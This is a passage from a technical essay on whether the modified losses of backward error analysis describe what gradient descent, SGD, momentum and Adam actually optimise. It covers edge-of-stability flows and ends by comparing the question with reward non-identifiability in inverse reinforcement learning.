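This term depends on the order of the batches, so Smith and colleagues average over all possible orders. Batch k comes before batch j in half of them, so each pair of different batches contributes ½Hⱼ∇Eₖ on average. Gradient flow on E over the same time has an h² term with the same pairs, but it also includes ½Hₖ∇Eₖ for every single batch. SGD has no such terms, because the step on a batch cannot come before itself. Making up for these missing terms produces a penalty on the minibatch gradients, and the modified loss is

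E + (h/4) × the average of |∇Eₖ|² over the batches.

The penalty in the SGD modified loss is the sum of (h/4)|∇E|², which also appears in full-batch descent, and h/4 times the variance of the minibatch gradients around ∇E. For example, let E be the average of the losses x² and 4y², with one example per batch and h = 0.02. One epoch multiplies y by 0.84, whichever example comes first. Over the same time, the flow on E gives 0.852, the flow on the full-batch modified loss gives 0.847, and the flow on the SGD modified loss gives 0.841.

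Larger batches average out the differences between examples, so the variance part of the penalty shrinks as the batch size B grows and vanishes when the batch is the whole dataset. When B is small and the examples' gradients are diverse, the penalty is roughly proportional to h/B. Two training runs with the same nominal loss and learning rate can therefore have different modified losses if their batch sizes differ. The penalty can also move the minimum, because at a minimum of E the full gradient is zero but the minibatch gradients usually aren't, unless the model fits every example.

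Smith and colleagues stress that they study the mean evolution of SGD, "not the path of individual trajectories". A single run would agree with the mean at this order if it went through the same batches forwards in one epoch and backwards in the next. A more serious limitation of their analysis is that mh has to be small. With 1,000 batches per epoch and h = 0.1, mh is 100, so there is little reason to expect the neglected terms to be small. They acknowledge that the approximation is extreme.

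Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derive a modified loss for the exact batches that a run used, without averaging. This loss includes a term that falls when the gradients of later batches align with those of earlier ones. But the loss also depends on the model's parameters at the start of the steps it describes, so it changes during training.

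They justify this by pointing out that backward error analysis fixes f₁ only at the point where a step begins. If the loss may depend on that point, θ₀, then E + (h/2)∇E(θ)·∇E(θ₀) is accurate to the same order in h as Barrett and Dherin's loss. In the running example it is more accurate. From (1, 1), its flow reaches (0.801, 0.229), while the flow of Barrett and Dherin's loss reaches (0.803, 0.326) and the actual step reaches (0.8, 0.2).

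If we can choose a different function for each starting point, matching a step is trivial, because gradient flow on a linear function with gradient ∇E(θ₀) reproduces the step from θ₀ exactly. So close tracking alone doesn't single out E + (h/4)|∇E|². We also have to require the same function to work from every starting point, which determines the correction at order h.

### Momentum and Adam

An optimiser with momentum adds a fraction β of its previous step to each new one, so its steps combine gradients from earlier points on the path. In the earlier work on memory, Cattaneo and Shigida express each past position as the current position plus the distance covered since, and expand the old gradients around the current point. For full batches, once the effect of the start has died away, the result is close to plain gradient descent with learning rate h/(1 − β) on

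E + [hβ/(2(1 − β)²)] |∇E|².

Replacing those discrete steps with a flow adds the correction that any gradient descent has, at the larger learning rate. The coefficient of |∇E|² then becomes h(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)²), which agrees with the equation that *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) quotes from earlier work. With the common choice β = 0.9, the coefficient is 45h for the discrete steps and 47.5h for the flow. Plain gradient descent with the same effective learning rate, 10h, would have 0 and 2.5h. So which loss the optimiser follows depends on whether we compare it with discrete steps or with a flow.

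*Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) replaces the discrete approximation with an exact result. If the step size h is small enough, full-batch runs with momentum quickly approach a surface in the space of positions and velocities, on which momentum is exactly gradient descent on a modified loss. This loss has no closed formula in general.

The condition on h can be strict. For a quadratic loss, their formula requires h times the largest curvature to be below (1 − √β)². On E with β = 0.9, h must be below about 0.00066, although momentum remains stable up to h = 0.95. Between these limits, the run oscillates around the minimum and produces the spirals that no smooth metric could explain.

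Adam differs more. It has one memory parameter, β₁, for its average of past gradients and another, β₂, for its average of their squares. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida find that when the gradients are large compared with Adam's stabilising constant, the full-batch modified loss is approximately

E + (h/2)[(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] × (the sum of the absolute partial derivatives of E).

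With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the coefficient is −990h, so the correction lowers the modified loss more where the gradient is larger. When a run moves into a flatter region, Adam's denominator still includes the larger gradients from earlier steps, so the steps are shorter than they would be without memory.

With h = 0.001, the formula reduces the speed in the x direction of E by about 10% at x = 10 and by 99% at x = 1. A first-order correction is reliable only when it is small, so the formula can't be relied on at x = 1, where the correction removes nearly all the motion.

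Adam's modified motion is steepest descent on the modified loss under a metric that varies across parameter space, so it isn't Euclidean gradient flow either. Each parameter's velocity is minus the partial derivative of the modified loss, divided by the absolute value of the partial derivative of E. When the stabilising constant is large compared with the gradients, as can happen late in training, the ordinary penalty on |∇E|² returns.

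Minibatch noise can change the effect of Adam's settings. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) removes Adam's memory of past gradients, averages over the order of the batches and keeps the largest terms. Raising β₂ strengthens the reward for steepness when batches are large, as in the full-batch formula, but can counteract it when they are small. The batch size at which this switch happens is related to how noisy the gradients are. The paper's language-model experiments agree with the predicted directions of these effects, which is a weaker test than checking that a run follows the predicted path.

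### How closely do real runs follow the modified flow?

Barrett and Dherin compared paths directly in a model with two parameters, a and b, which multiplies its input by ab. If the input and the target are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. Runs with larger learning rates took longer paths and reached points on the curve with smaller a² + b². The modified flow stayed closer to these paths than the flow on the nominal loss did.

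Gradient flow on the nominal loss never changes the quantity a² − b². A gradient descent step of size h multiplies it by exactly 1 − h²r², where r = 1 − ab is the model's error. The modified flow shrinks it at a relative rate of hr², which over a time h gives the same reduction to order h². Any change in a² − b² is therefore an effect of the finite step, and the first correction predicts it to that order.

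*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) tests modified flows in a large network using changes to the weights that leave the network's output unchanged. For example, if a layer's output is normalised, rescaling the weights that feed it doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient is at right angles to those weights. Gradient flow therefore keeps the length of the weight vector constant, but by Pythagoras's theorem each discrete step of size h adds h²|∇E|² to the squared length. The modified flow has the same growth to leading order.

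Kunin and colleagues extended the flow to include momentum, minibatches and weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at each step), and derived formulas for such combinations of parameters. They checked the formulas against VGG-16, an image-recognition network, trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs. The squared lengths changed smoothly, although individual weights moved chaotically.

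This test is demanding in one respect, because without weight decay the nominal flow predicts no change in these quantities. But they are only a few combinations of parameters, chosen because symmetry makes their motion simple, so a modified flow could describe them accurately and still be wrong about the rest of the path.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a more general measurement, which compares each update with the gradient of the nominal loss and fits a penalty whose gradient accounts for the difference. The method recovered penalties they had added to the training loss, and it reproduced the penalty that theory predicts for stopping a linear regression early. Penalties whose gradients point in nearly the same direction are hard to tell apart, and Rudoler and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't by itself show that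 the penalty reproduces the original model.

In plain full-batch gradient descent, each update is exactly −h∇E, so detecting the (h/4)|∇E|² penalty requires comparing the steps with a smooth path rather than examining a single step. With minibatches or momentum, the update does differ from −h∇E at each step.

### Two uses from 2026

A graph neural network predicts a label for each node of a graph from the features of that node and its neighbours. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Vaysse and colleagues, 2026) studies training on random subsets of the nodes. This drops every edge between nodes in different subsets, so even the average of the batch losses differs from the loss on the full graph. The modified loss is that average plus h/4 times the squared length of its gradient and h/4 times the variance of the batch gradients.

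They tried to isolate the effect of the variance term by combining the gradients of all the batches into one update, which removes the term. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, on a large graph of products.

| Training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 72.0 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| Random subsets, one combined update | 70.9 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Random subsets, one update per batch | 77.7 | 82.6 | 83.2 |

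Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement from the second row to the third to the implicit penalty. With SGD the difference is large, but separate updates also mean many more steps per pass through the data, which could by itself raise accuracy. With Adam, for which they didn't derive the formula, the difference is within the margin of error.

They also measured the variance term before training and found it far smaller for random subsets than for methods that try to preserve the structure of the graph, which they count as an advantage of random subsets. For both explanations to hold, the penalty must help when small and hurt when large, and the accuracy figures alone can't establish that.

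In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a network to reproduce its input from noisy examples. In the simplest version, the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 minimises the average loss. They predict where SGD will settle from the "entropic loss", which is the average loss plus h/4 times the expected squared length of the minibatch gradient, where h is the step size. With one example per batch, the added term on the curve is h(w₁² + w₂²), which is lowest where both weights are 1 or both are −1. Runs with h = 0.01 quickly reached the curve, then drifted along it to one of those two points.

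An exact calculation confirms the rate of this drift. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − 4h²(error × input)², which averages 1 − 4h², or 0.9996, on the curve. The entropic loss gives the same rate to leading order.

When w₁ and w₂ are matrices, the theory predicts that the singular values of w₁ are the fourth roots of the noise variances. If the noise has 16 times the variance in one direction as in another, the first layer should stretch that direction twice as much. Arditi and colleagues report that trained networks closely match such predictions. They also find that writing each weight matrix as a product of two others leads SGD to a different solution, although the network can represent the same functions.

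This is good evidence that the correction can determine the outcome when the nominal loss does not distinguish between the possible outcomes. It concerns where linear networks end up, though, and the derivation does not describe whole runs. Arditi and colleagues draw fresh examples for every batch. Smith and colleagues point out that, under such sampling, random scatter between runs appears at order h, while the bias appears only at order h². A deterministic flow on the entropic loss leaves out this scatter.

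### What the theorems license

Papers make claims of very different strength about similar results. Barrett and Dherin write that gradient descent follows a path "closer to the exact continuous path" on the modified loss. Rosca and Deisenroth say it can be seen as "implicitly minimising the modified loss". Wang and colleagues say that SGD on sampled graphs "implicitly minimizes" their modified loss. According to *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited* (2026), Barrett and Dherin show that a single step "maps to the exact flow of a modified loss", although the formula that follows this claim has an unspecified remainder of order h².

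Barrett and Dherin's wording is the most accurate. For a sufficiently smooth E and a fixed stretch of training time, the gap between the steps of full-batch gradient descent and the flow on the modified loss shrinks like h², while the gap to the flow on E shrinks like h. This is an approximate version of the velocity condition. For SGD, the corresponding statement is about an average over batch orders. Wang and colleagues speak of minimising a modified loss only if the corrected vector field is the gradient of some function. Rosca and Deisenroth point out that this condition can fail even at first order when two networks train together, each on its own loss.

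E remains the better candidate under the step condition. At (1, 1) with h = 0.2, the program moves by (−0.2, −0.8), which is exactly −h∇E. Gradient descent on the modified loss would move by (−0.22, −1.12), and describing its path as a gradient flow would require a further correction to the loss. So gradient descent on E resembles gradient *flow* on the modified loss, not gradient descent on it.

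Even the modified flow can be described without a modified loss. Its velocity is

−∇E − (h/2)H∇E = −(I + (h/2)H)∇E,

where I is the identity matrix. If every curvature of E is above −2/h, the matrix in brackets is symmetric and positive, so its inverse is a metric. Under that metric, the same motion is steepest descent on E. In the example, the matrix has 1.1 and 1.4 on its diagonal, and multiplying the gradient (x, 4y) by it gives (1.1x, 5.6y), the gradient of the modified loss. The mathematics of full-batch gradient descent therefore doesn't tell us whether finite steps change the loss or the measure of distance.

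For SGD, changing the metric cannot account for the whole correction. In any metric, steepest descent on the average loss stops where the gradient of that loss is zero, so it would stop on reaching the curve w₁w₂ = 1. In the runs of Arditi and colleagues, the weights kept moving along the curve.

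## Does the best-fitting modified loss deserve to be called the objective?

Under Euclidean distance, gradient flow on the modified loss E + (h/4)|∇E|² tracks full-batch gradient descent more closely than gradient flow on the nominal loss E does. This suggests that the objective is the function whose gradient flow, under the same distance, best predicts the run. The same function has to work from every starting point, because some contrived function fits almost any single run perfectly. If this criterion is sound, more accurate corrections should keep producing more accurate losses.

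### The next correction

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, derive the next term. Let D be the rate at which H, the matrix of second derivatives, changes when the parameters move with velocity ∇E. D is a symmetric matrix built from the third derivatives of E. The more accurate flow has velocity

−∇E − (h/2)H∇E − h²(⅓H²∇E + (1/12)D∇E).

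After one step its error is of order h⁴, compared with h³ for the flow on the modified loss. It is a gradient flow only if the expression in brackets is the gradient of some function. A smooth vector field on the whole parameter space is a gradient exactly when its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric, which gives a test:

1. The function ∇EᵀH∇E has gradient 2H²∇E + D∇E, with the two terms in the ratio 2:1. In the brackets the ratio is 4:1.
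2. The bracketed expression therefore equals 1/12 of that gradient plus ⅙H²∇E, and it is a gradient only if H²∇E is one.
3. The matrix of partial derivatives of H²∇E is the sum of H³, HD and the rate at which H changes along H∇E. The first and last of these are symmetric.
4. HD is symmetric only if HD = DH, that is, if H and D commute.

With one parameter, H and D are numbers, so they always commute. They also commute on a quadratic loss, where D is zero, and on a sum of separate functions of each parameter, where both matrices are diagonal. On most other losses they don't commute, and then no function has a Euclidean gradient flow this accurate, though E itself would serve as the potential under a suitable metric.

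Even with two weights, the flow can fail to be a gradient. For the loss ½(1 − ab)², H and D commute only where a² = b² or ab = 1. If we add up the component of the velocity along a small anticlockwise loop near (1, 0), a gradient would give zero, but this flow gives h²/3 times the area of the loop. With h = 0.1, this is a small violation of 0.0033 per unit of area.

Cattaneo and Shigida published the corresponding result for momentum and remarked that the term is "in general not a gradient". The coefficients of H²∇E and D∇E in their flow are proportional to (1 + 4β + β²)/3 and (1 + 10β + β²)/12, which become ⅓ and 1/12 when β = 0. Their ratio falls towards 2:1 as β approaches 1 and is 2.002:1 at β = 0.9. But the whole correction also grows as β approaches 1, and the leftover multiple of H²∇E is the same as for plain gradient descent with learning rate h/(1 − β).

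That match suggests the problem comes from replacing steps with a flow, not from the optimiser's memory. When Cattaneo and Shigida approximate momentum by discrete steps of plain gradient descent, they find a modified loss at every order. The next term in that loss is a multiple of ∇EᵀH∇E, whose gradient has the required 2:1 ratio.

Rosca (2023) points out in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* that backward error analysis doesn't always produce a gradient. Letting the loss depend on where each step begins restores a gradient, but the loss is then no longer the single function that the criterion requires.

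We could instead keep the loss and accept the error. Adding c h²∇EᵀH∇E to the modified loss leaves an error of order h³ per step for any constant c. With c = 1/6 the new loss accounts for the H²∇E term but not the third-derivative term, and with c = 1/12 it does the reverse. Which one predicts better depends on E and on where the run goes, so there is no longer one loss that always fits best.

### Can we add up all the corrections?

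On a quadratic loss every correction is a gradient, and we can find the sum directly. In a direction with curvature λ, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − hλ. A flow does the same in time h if it changes that distance at the relative rate log(1 − hλ)/h. Expanding the logarithm gives

−λ(1 + hλ/2 + (hλ)²/3 + …),

whose first terms are the nominal flow, the first correction and the H² part of the next.

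For E = ½(x² + 4y²) with h = 0.2, the sum changes the curvatures from 1 and 4 to 1.116 and 8.047. Gradient flow on ½(1.116x² + 8.047y²) from (1, 1) therefore passes exactly through (0.8, 0.2) and (0.64, 0.04), and it reproduces the gradient descent steps from every other starting point too. The series for the y curvature converges slowly, with first partial sums of 4, 5.6, 6.45 and 6.97.

On other losses the series usually has no sum, however small the learning rate. Smith and colleagues point out that the method assumes an analytic vector field, one that equals its own Taylor series near the current parameters. Networks with piecewise-linear units violate this assumption at the points where those units switch. Even for analytic losses, the terms become unmanageable. Cattaneo and Shigida index them by rooted trees (branching diagrams with one marked point), with two trees for the correction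 above and 719 for the ninth. The nth correction also involves derivatives of order n + 1, whose size can grow factorially with n.

A series whose nth term is n!·hⁿ shows the typical behaviour. With h = 0.1, the terms shrink until about the tenth, which is 0.00036, and then grow, passing 1 at the twenty-fifth. It is best to stop near the smallest term, which is called optimal truncation. With h = 0.05, the smallest term is about the twentieth, which is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Halving the learning rate therefore makes the unavoidable error thousands of times smaller.

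Barrett and Dherin apply a theorem about backward error analysis, proved by Ernst Hairer and Christian Lubich in 1997, to gradient descent. Below some learning rate, the motion given by an optimal truncation of the series is exponentially close to the steps. They call this motion a gradient flow, but beyond the first correction it generally isn't one. The theorem therefore guarantees a very accurate smooth motion, but not a loss for it to descend. The best place to truncate also depends on the learning rate, so there is no single final formula.

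### When a step crosses the minimum

If h = 0.3, a step on E multiplies y by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Starting at 1, y goes to −0.2, 0.04 and −0.008, changing sign at every step. The series for log(1 − hλ) converges only when hλ is below 1. Here hλ is 1.2, so the terms start at 1.2, fall to about 0.5 and then grow without limit.

No other method of summation would produce a real flow that makes these steps. With one parameter, a path from 1 to −0.2 has to pass through the minimum at 0, where gradient descent and any flow that matches it stand still. With two parameters, a path could go round the minimum, but a step at h = 0.3 reverses the sign of y and not of x. This flips the plane over, which a smooth flow whose velocity depends only on position cannot do. A contrived flow could still pass through the points of one run, but it would not match neighbouring runs.

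The table gives the factor by which each motion multiplies the distance from the minimum during one step on a quadratic loss.

| hλ | Gradient descent | Flow on E | Flow on the modified loss | With the next correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.326 | 0.275 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.0006 |

In the second row, further corrections push the prediction towards zero, so the error never falls below 0.2. In the third row, gradient descent moves away from the minimum, but every truncated flow approaches it, and does so faster with each added correction. Rosca and colleagues prove that, on a quadratic loss with a minimum, the loss falls along every truncated flow.

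### The edge of stability

These failures matter because training often doesn't keep hλ small. In 2021 Cohen and other colleagues trained many networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the largest curvature, or sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/h. Rosca and colleagues report that the pattern held across architectures, types of data and loss functions. With squared error the sharpness stays near 2/h indefinitely, whereas with cross-entropy it falls late in training.

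*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) divides such a run into three phases. At first the loss falls steadily, gradient flow is accurate and the sharpness climbs. When the sharpness reaches 2/h, the gradient spikes and the loss fluctuates violently. The run then settles into the regular oscillations of the edge of stability. The series for log(1 − hλ) stops converging once the sharpness passes 1/h, half the threshold, so it can fail while the loss is still falling at every step.

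The valley (1 + x²)y² shows how a network can survive steps that would diverge on a bowl. On the valley floor, where y = 0, the curvature across the valley is 2(1 + x²). With h = 0.5 the rule for one step is simple:

new x = x(1 − y²), new y = −x²y.

If x is above 1, the curvature on the floor is above 2/h = 4, and y changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step. From (1.2, 0.1), the run reaches y = −0.36 after five steps, and the loss rises from 0.024 to 0.24. But each step also multiplies x by 1 − y², which reduces it. Once x is below 1, the oscillation dies away, and the run ends near x = 0.68, where the curvature is about 2.9.

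Gradient flow from the same point stops at x ≈ 1.198, and the flow on E + (h/4)|∇E|² stops at x ≈ 1.196. The modified loss here misses nearly all of the effect of finite steps, which it is meant to capture. The correction favours flatter regions, as the run does, but the modified flow stops on the valley floor before moving far along it.

### A flow through complex numbers

Rosca and colleagues drop every term that contains third or higher derivatives of the loss, sum the rest in each direction of curvature, and call the result the principal flow. In a direction with curvature λ, the velocity is the gradient's component multiplied by log(1 − hλ)/(hλ), where h is the step size.

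When hλ is above 1, this is the logarithm of a negative number, which is complex. For y at h = 0.3, log(−0.2) is −1.609 + πi. Halfway through the first step y is 0.447i, and at the end it is −0.2, so the path goes round the origin in the complex plane instead of through it. The principal flow reproduces gradient descent exactly on any quadratic loss, so its oscillation shrinks when λ is between 1/h and 2/h and grows when λ is above 2/h.

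Adding 2πi to the logarithm makes the path circle the origin more often but leaves the positions after whole steps unchanged, so the steps on a quadratic loss don't determine a unique complex flow. Rosca and colleagues also acknowledge that the principal flow isn't always descent on a real-valued loss. Its h² term, ⅓H²∇E, fails the symmetry test whenever H and D don't commute.

The flow requires all the curvatures and their directions at every moment, so Rosca and colleagues could simulate it only for small networks. Over a few steps it tracked gradient descent better than the flows on E and on the modified loss. When the sharpness was above 2/h, its error accumulated over more steps, probably because the simulated parameters became complex-valued and stayed that way, whereas gradient descent's parameters are real after every step. On a five-layer network at the edge of stability, trained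 on the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, it predicted rises in the loss where the other two flows predicted falls.

For a larger image network, VGG on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they tested only predictions of the gradient's component along the sharpest direction after a single step. If that direction and its curvature are held fixed during the step, the principal flow predicts that the component is multiplied by 1 − hλ. This prediction was substantially more accurate than those of the other two flows, though it became less accurate when the gradient was large.

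### Averaging out the oscillations

The central flow of Cohen and colleagues follows the averaged path, not the individual steps. Suppose the parameters oscillate by ±s in one direction, whose curvature λ varies from place to place. The average gradient over the oscillation is then approximately

∇E + ½s²∇λ,

with both terms evaluated at the centre. The oscillation therefore pushes the centre towards flatter regions. In the valley the second term is 2xs² in the x direction, which is exactly the average gradient there.

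The central flow also depends on s, the size of the oscillation. If ordinary descent would raise the sharpness above 2/h, s takes the value at which the push towards flatter regions cancels the rise. When several directions are unstable at once, finding their oscillations means solving a constrained matrix problem at every moment. Regis and Chewi explain the result geometrically as gradient flow on the nominal loss, confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/h.

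The nominal loss is therefore a candidate for the objective again in a regime where the first modified loss fails. A defender of modified losses could reply that confinement is itself a modification, since descent on a function that equals E where the sharpness is at most 2/h and is infinite elsewhere produces the same confined motion. This function is a modified loss of a kind, but it sets a hard limit on sharpness, whereas the earlier modified loss penalised steepness gradually.

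According to Cohen and colleagues, central flows predict long stretches of training on generic neural networks with high numerical accuracy. But they predict the averaged path, so they give the size of the oscillations and not the position at each step. They also describe sudden bursts less well. In the valley, a run that starts above the wall at x = 1 is carried well past it, to x = 0.68.

### Following two successive steps

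Regis and Chewi criticise the derivation of the central flow for relying on heuristic approximations. They replace the point that moves through parameter space with a rod, whose ends are two successive positions of the run. If w is the midpoint and d is half the difference between the positions, then the ends are w + d and w − d. Over one step the midpoint moves by exactly

−(h/2)[∇E(w + d) + ∇E(w − d)].

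When the run bounces from side to side, d changes sign at each step but the matrix ddᵀ may change slowly, so Regis and Chewi track ddᵀ instead. They write exact one-step equations for the midpoint and ddᵀ, then turn these into a flow, adding a backward-error correction only for the midpoint.

Rod Flow has a close connection to the first modified loss. Let M(w) be the average of E at the two ends of a rod that keeps its length and direction. The velocity of the midpoint, in the time units of gradient flow, is then minus the gradient of

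M + (h/4)|∇M|².

This is Barrett and Dherin's formula with E replaced by its average over the rod. But the rod changes during training, so the midpoint doesn't descend one fixed function of the parameters.

For a rod centred on the minimum of a quadratic loss, the flow multiplies the squared half-length by e^(h²λ²/2 − 2) per step. Gradient descent multiplies the squared half-difference by (1 − hλ)². Both factors are 1 at hλ = 2. At 2.1 they are 1.23 for the flow and 1.21 for gradient descent, and at 1.2 they are 0.28 and 0.04. The flow therefore describes gradient descent much less accurately away from hλ = 2, the threshold it was designed for.

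Near the threshold, Rod Flow also predicts how large the oscillations become. On the loss 2w² − ¼w⁴, the curvature at w = 0 is 4, while 2/h is 3.33 if h = 0.6. Gradient descent would diverge on a purely quadratic loss with that curvature. Rod Flow predicts a steady oscillation whose squared size is 4 − 3.33 ≈ 0.67, which puts the two endpoints at w ≈ ±0.816. Gradient descent can alternate between exactly those two points.

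Regis and Chewi tested Rod Flow and the central flow on a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer. On all three, both flows stayed orders of magnitude closer to the averaged path than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. But Regis and Chewi started all the flows after the turbulent phase, once the oscillations had become regular. They acknowledge that no differential equation can follow the sudden jumps when the gradient spikes.

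### The nominal loss already predicts the run exactly

These comparisons are all between smooth motions. The program's rule, a step of −h∇E, is exact for full-batch runs at every curvature and learning rate, apart from rounding. In the last row of the table above, where every real flow moves the wrong way, the rule gives −1.1. If discrete descriptions are allowed, no modified loss can predict plain full-batch gradient descent better than E does. For SGD, the exact description is the same rule applied to the loss of each batch in the order the run used them.

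The criterion therefore favours the modified loss only if we first exclude the rule in the code. Rosca and colleagues give several reasons for preferring flows. Mathematicians have well-developed tools for studying their stability, conserved quantities are easier to find, and proofs are often shorter. For example, the chain rule shows in one line that E falls along its gradient flow, whereas a proof for finite steps needs assumptions about the shape of E. These are good reasons to study flows, but they concern ease of analysis and give no reason to think that the program minimises the flow's potential.

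Some of the flows' successes also follow directly from the rule. In the VGG test, the gradient after a step is approximately ∇E − hH∇E, so its component along the sharpest direction is about 1 − hλ times the old one. The principal flow makes the same prediction using complex numbers, which this calculation doesn't need. Rosca and colleagues themselves note that a discrete argument can motivate some of their findings.

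### Can a less accurate description explain more?

Defenders of modified losses can accept that the discrete rule is exact but argue that exactness isn't enough. We generally have to carry out a run to learn from the rule where it will end. A compact approximation can show which features of the loss matter and why a different learning rate leads somewhere else. In the valley, we can use the averaged gradient to explain why bouncing across the valley moves the run towards its flatter part, whereas the rule gives us a list of positions.

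Cohen and colleagues use central flows to explain how gradient descent makes progress even when the loss sometimes rises, and how adaptive optimisers steer towards regions where they can take larger steps. Rosca and colleagues go further and intervene. They trained a network to the edge of stability, then simulated a gradient flow reversed only along the sharpest direction, and this change alone made the loss rise. They also used their analysis to design a learning rate that adapts during training and lets the user trade stability against test performance.

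The reply succeeds as a defence of approximate descriptions. Predicting every position is only one aim, and someone who wants to know why the sharpness stops near 2/h learns little from a million exact updates. But these descriptions don't always take less computation than the updates themselves. Regis and Chewi say that Rod Flow needs less computation than the central flow, but is still computationally demanding compared with gradient descent and impractical as a substitute for it. Such descriptions are useful because they help us understand training, whether or not they save computation.

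The reply is weaker as an account of the objective. The most explanatory description changes as the run proceeds. Gradient flow on E may be adequate early on, though E + (h/4)|∇E|² may be needed to capture a small finite-step effect. At the edge of stability, E with a limit on sharpness does better. If we took the objective from the most useful description, it could change halfway through a run without any change to the code. It would also depend on whether we wanted to predict single steps, the averaged path or the endpoint. We can avoid both problems by treating each description as an account of how the program behaves while it descends E.

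Momentum is a harder case, because Cattaneo and Shigida's modified loss competes there without any flow. If h is small enough and the initial velocity suits the initial position, plain gradient descent on it matches the run exactly. For example, with β = 0.5 and h = 0.0125, momentum on E takes the same steps as plain gradient descent with learning rate 0.025 on approximately

½(1.027x² + 4.597y²).

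A nominal loss with memory and a modified loss without it predict a run equally well if the run starts with the right velocity. The usual start, with zero velocity, doesn't meet this condition. The velocity soon adjusts, but the delay can leave the parameters displaced by an amount of order h. An investigator who knows how the run started could use that displacement to tell the two descriptions apart.

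## What do methods for inferring rewards from behaviour reveal about inferring a loss?

Momentum on one loss and plain gradient descent on another can take the same steps, so we may be able to infer only which combinations of update rule and loss could have produced a run. Researchers who try to infer what an agent is pursuing from what it does have a similar problem, because they usually don't know exactly how it turns its aims into actions.

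### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour.

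Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identifies degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal. Any other constant reward does the same if episodes never end. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. They present this as a heuristic, and the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer such a reward.

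Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a less obvious ambiguity. Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes which policy is optimal, and neither does adding a term of a particular form, called potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to state s′, *Inverse RL* gives the term as

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and Φ is any function of the state. (Φ is called a potential, but in a different sense from the potential of a gradient flow.) Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the reward can make the optimal policy suboptimal, unless we assume more about the environment.

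Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can turn left, for a reward of 1 and the end of the episode, or turn right, for a reward of 0 and then 2 on the next step. Turning right is better, because its return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If Φ is −5 at the halfway state and zero elsewhere, shaping changes the two rewards for turning right to −4.5 and 7, but the return is still −4.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 1.8. In general, the shaping terms cancel along the way and leave only −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy.

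If a program trains the agent by gradient ascent on its expected return, the nominal loss is minus that return, as a function of the policy's parameters. Shaping changes this loss only by a constant, so exact gradient ascent takes the same steps with or without it. Rewards are therefore harder to recover than losses. An investigator could know the loss up to a constant and still be unable to tell whether the agent's reward for turning right is −4.5 or 0.

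### When does an ambiguity matter?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, relate such ambiguities to the kind of data and to how the reward function is used. Some reward functions can't be distinguished even with unlimited data, and which ones depends on whether the data are, for example, expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. Some changes to a reward function also make no difference to a particular use of it. An ambiguity is therefore harmless for that use if all the reward functions that the data can't distinguish from one another give the same result.

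The shaping in the example above is harmless to someone who wants the best policy at γ = 0.9, but it changes the best policy if they apply the recovered reward at γ = 0.6. The original reward still favours turning right, with a return of 1.2 against 1 for turning left. With the shaped reward, the return from turning right is 0.6 × 7 − 4.5 = −0.3, so turning left is now better.

The same test applies to losses. Confusing E with E² doesn't matter if we want to find the minimum, but it does if we want to predict how long gradient flow will take to get near it. Confusing E with 2E doesn't affect our predictions for the rest of a run once we have fitted the learning rate, so a method can be good enough for prediction without identifying the objective.

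### Planner and reward, update rule and loss

These results assume that we know how the agent acts on its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people systematically deviate from rational planning. They use the term "planner" for the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. If the planner is also unknown, behaviour constrains only the pair of planner and reward, and they prove that it cannot determine a unique pair.

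A planner that finds the best policy for a reward R behaves identically to one that finds the worst policy for −R. The same behaviour can also come from a planner that ignores its reward and follows a fixed list of actions, one for each state, in which case the reward could be zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable preference for simplicity doesn't exclude pairs other than the true one whose rewards would lead to very bad results if we acted on them. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. The fixed list needn't be more complicated than the true pair either, because the true pair already contains enough information to generate it. Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help, since each pair can fit the behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which we can't deduce from observations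 alone.

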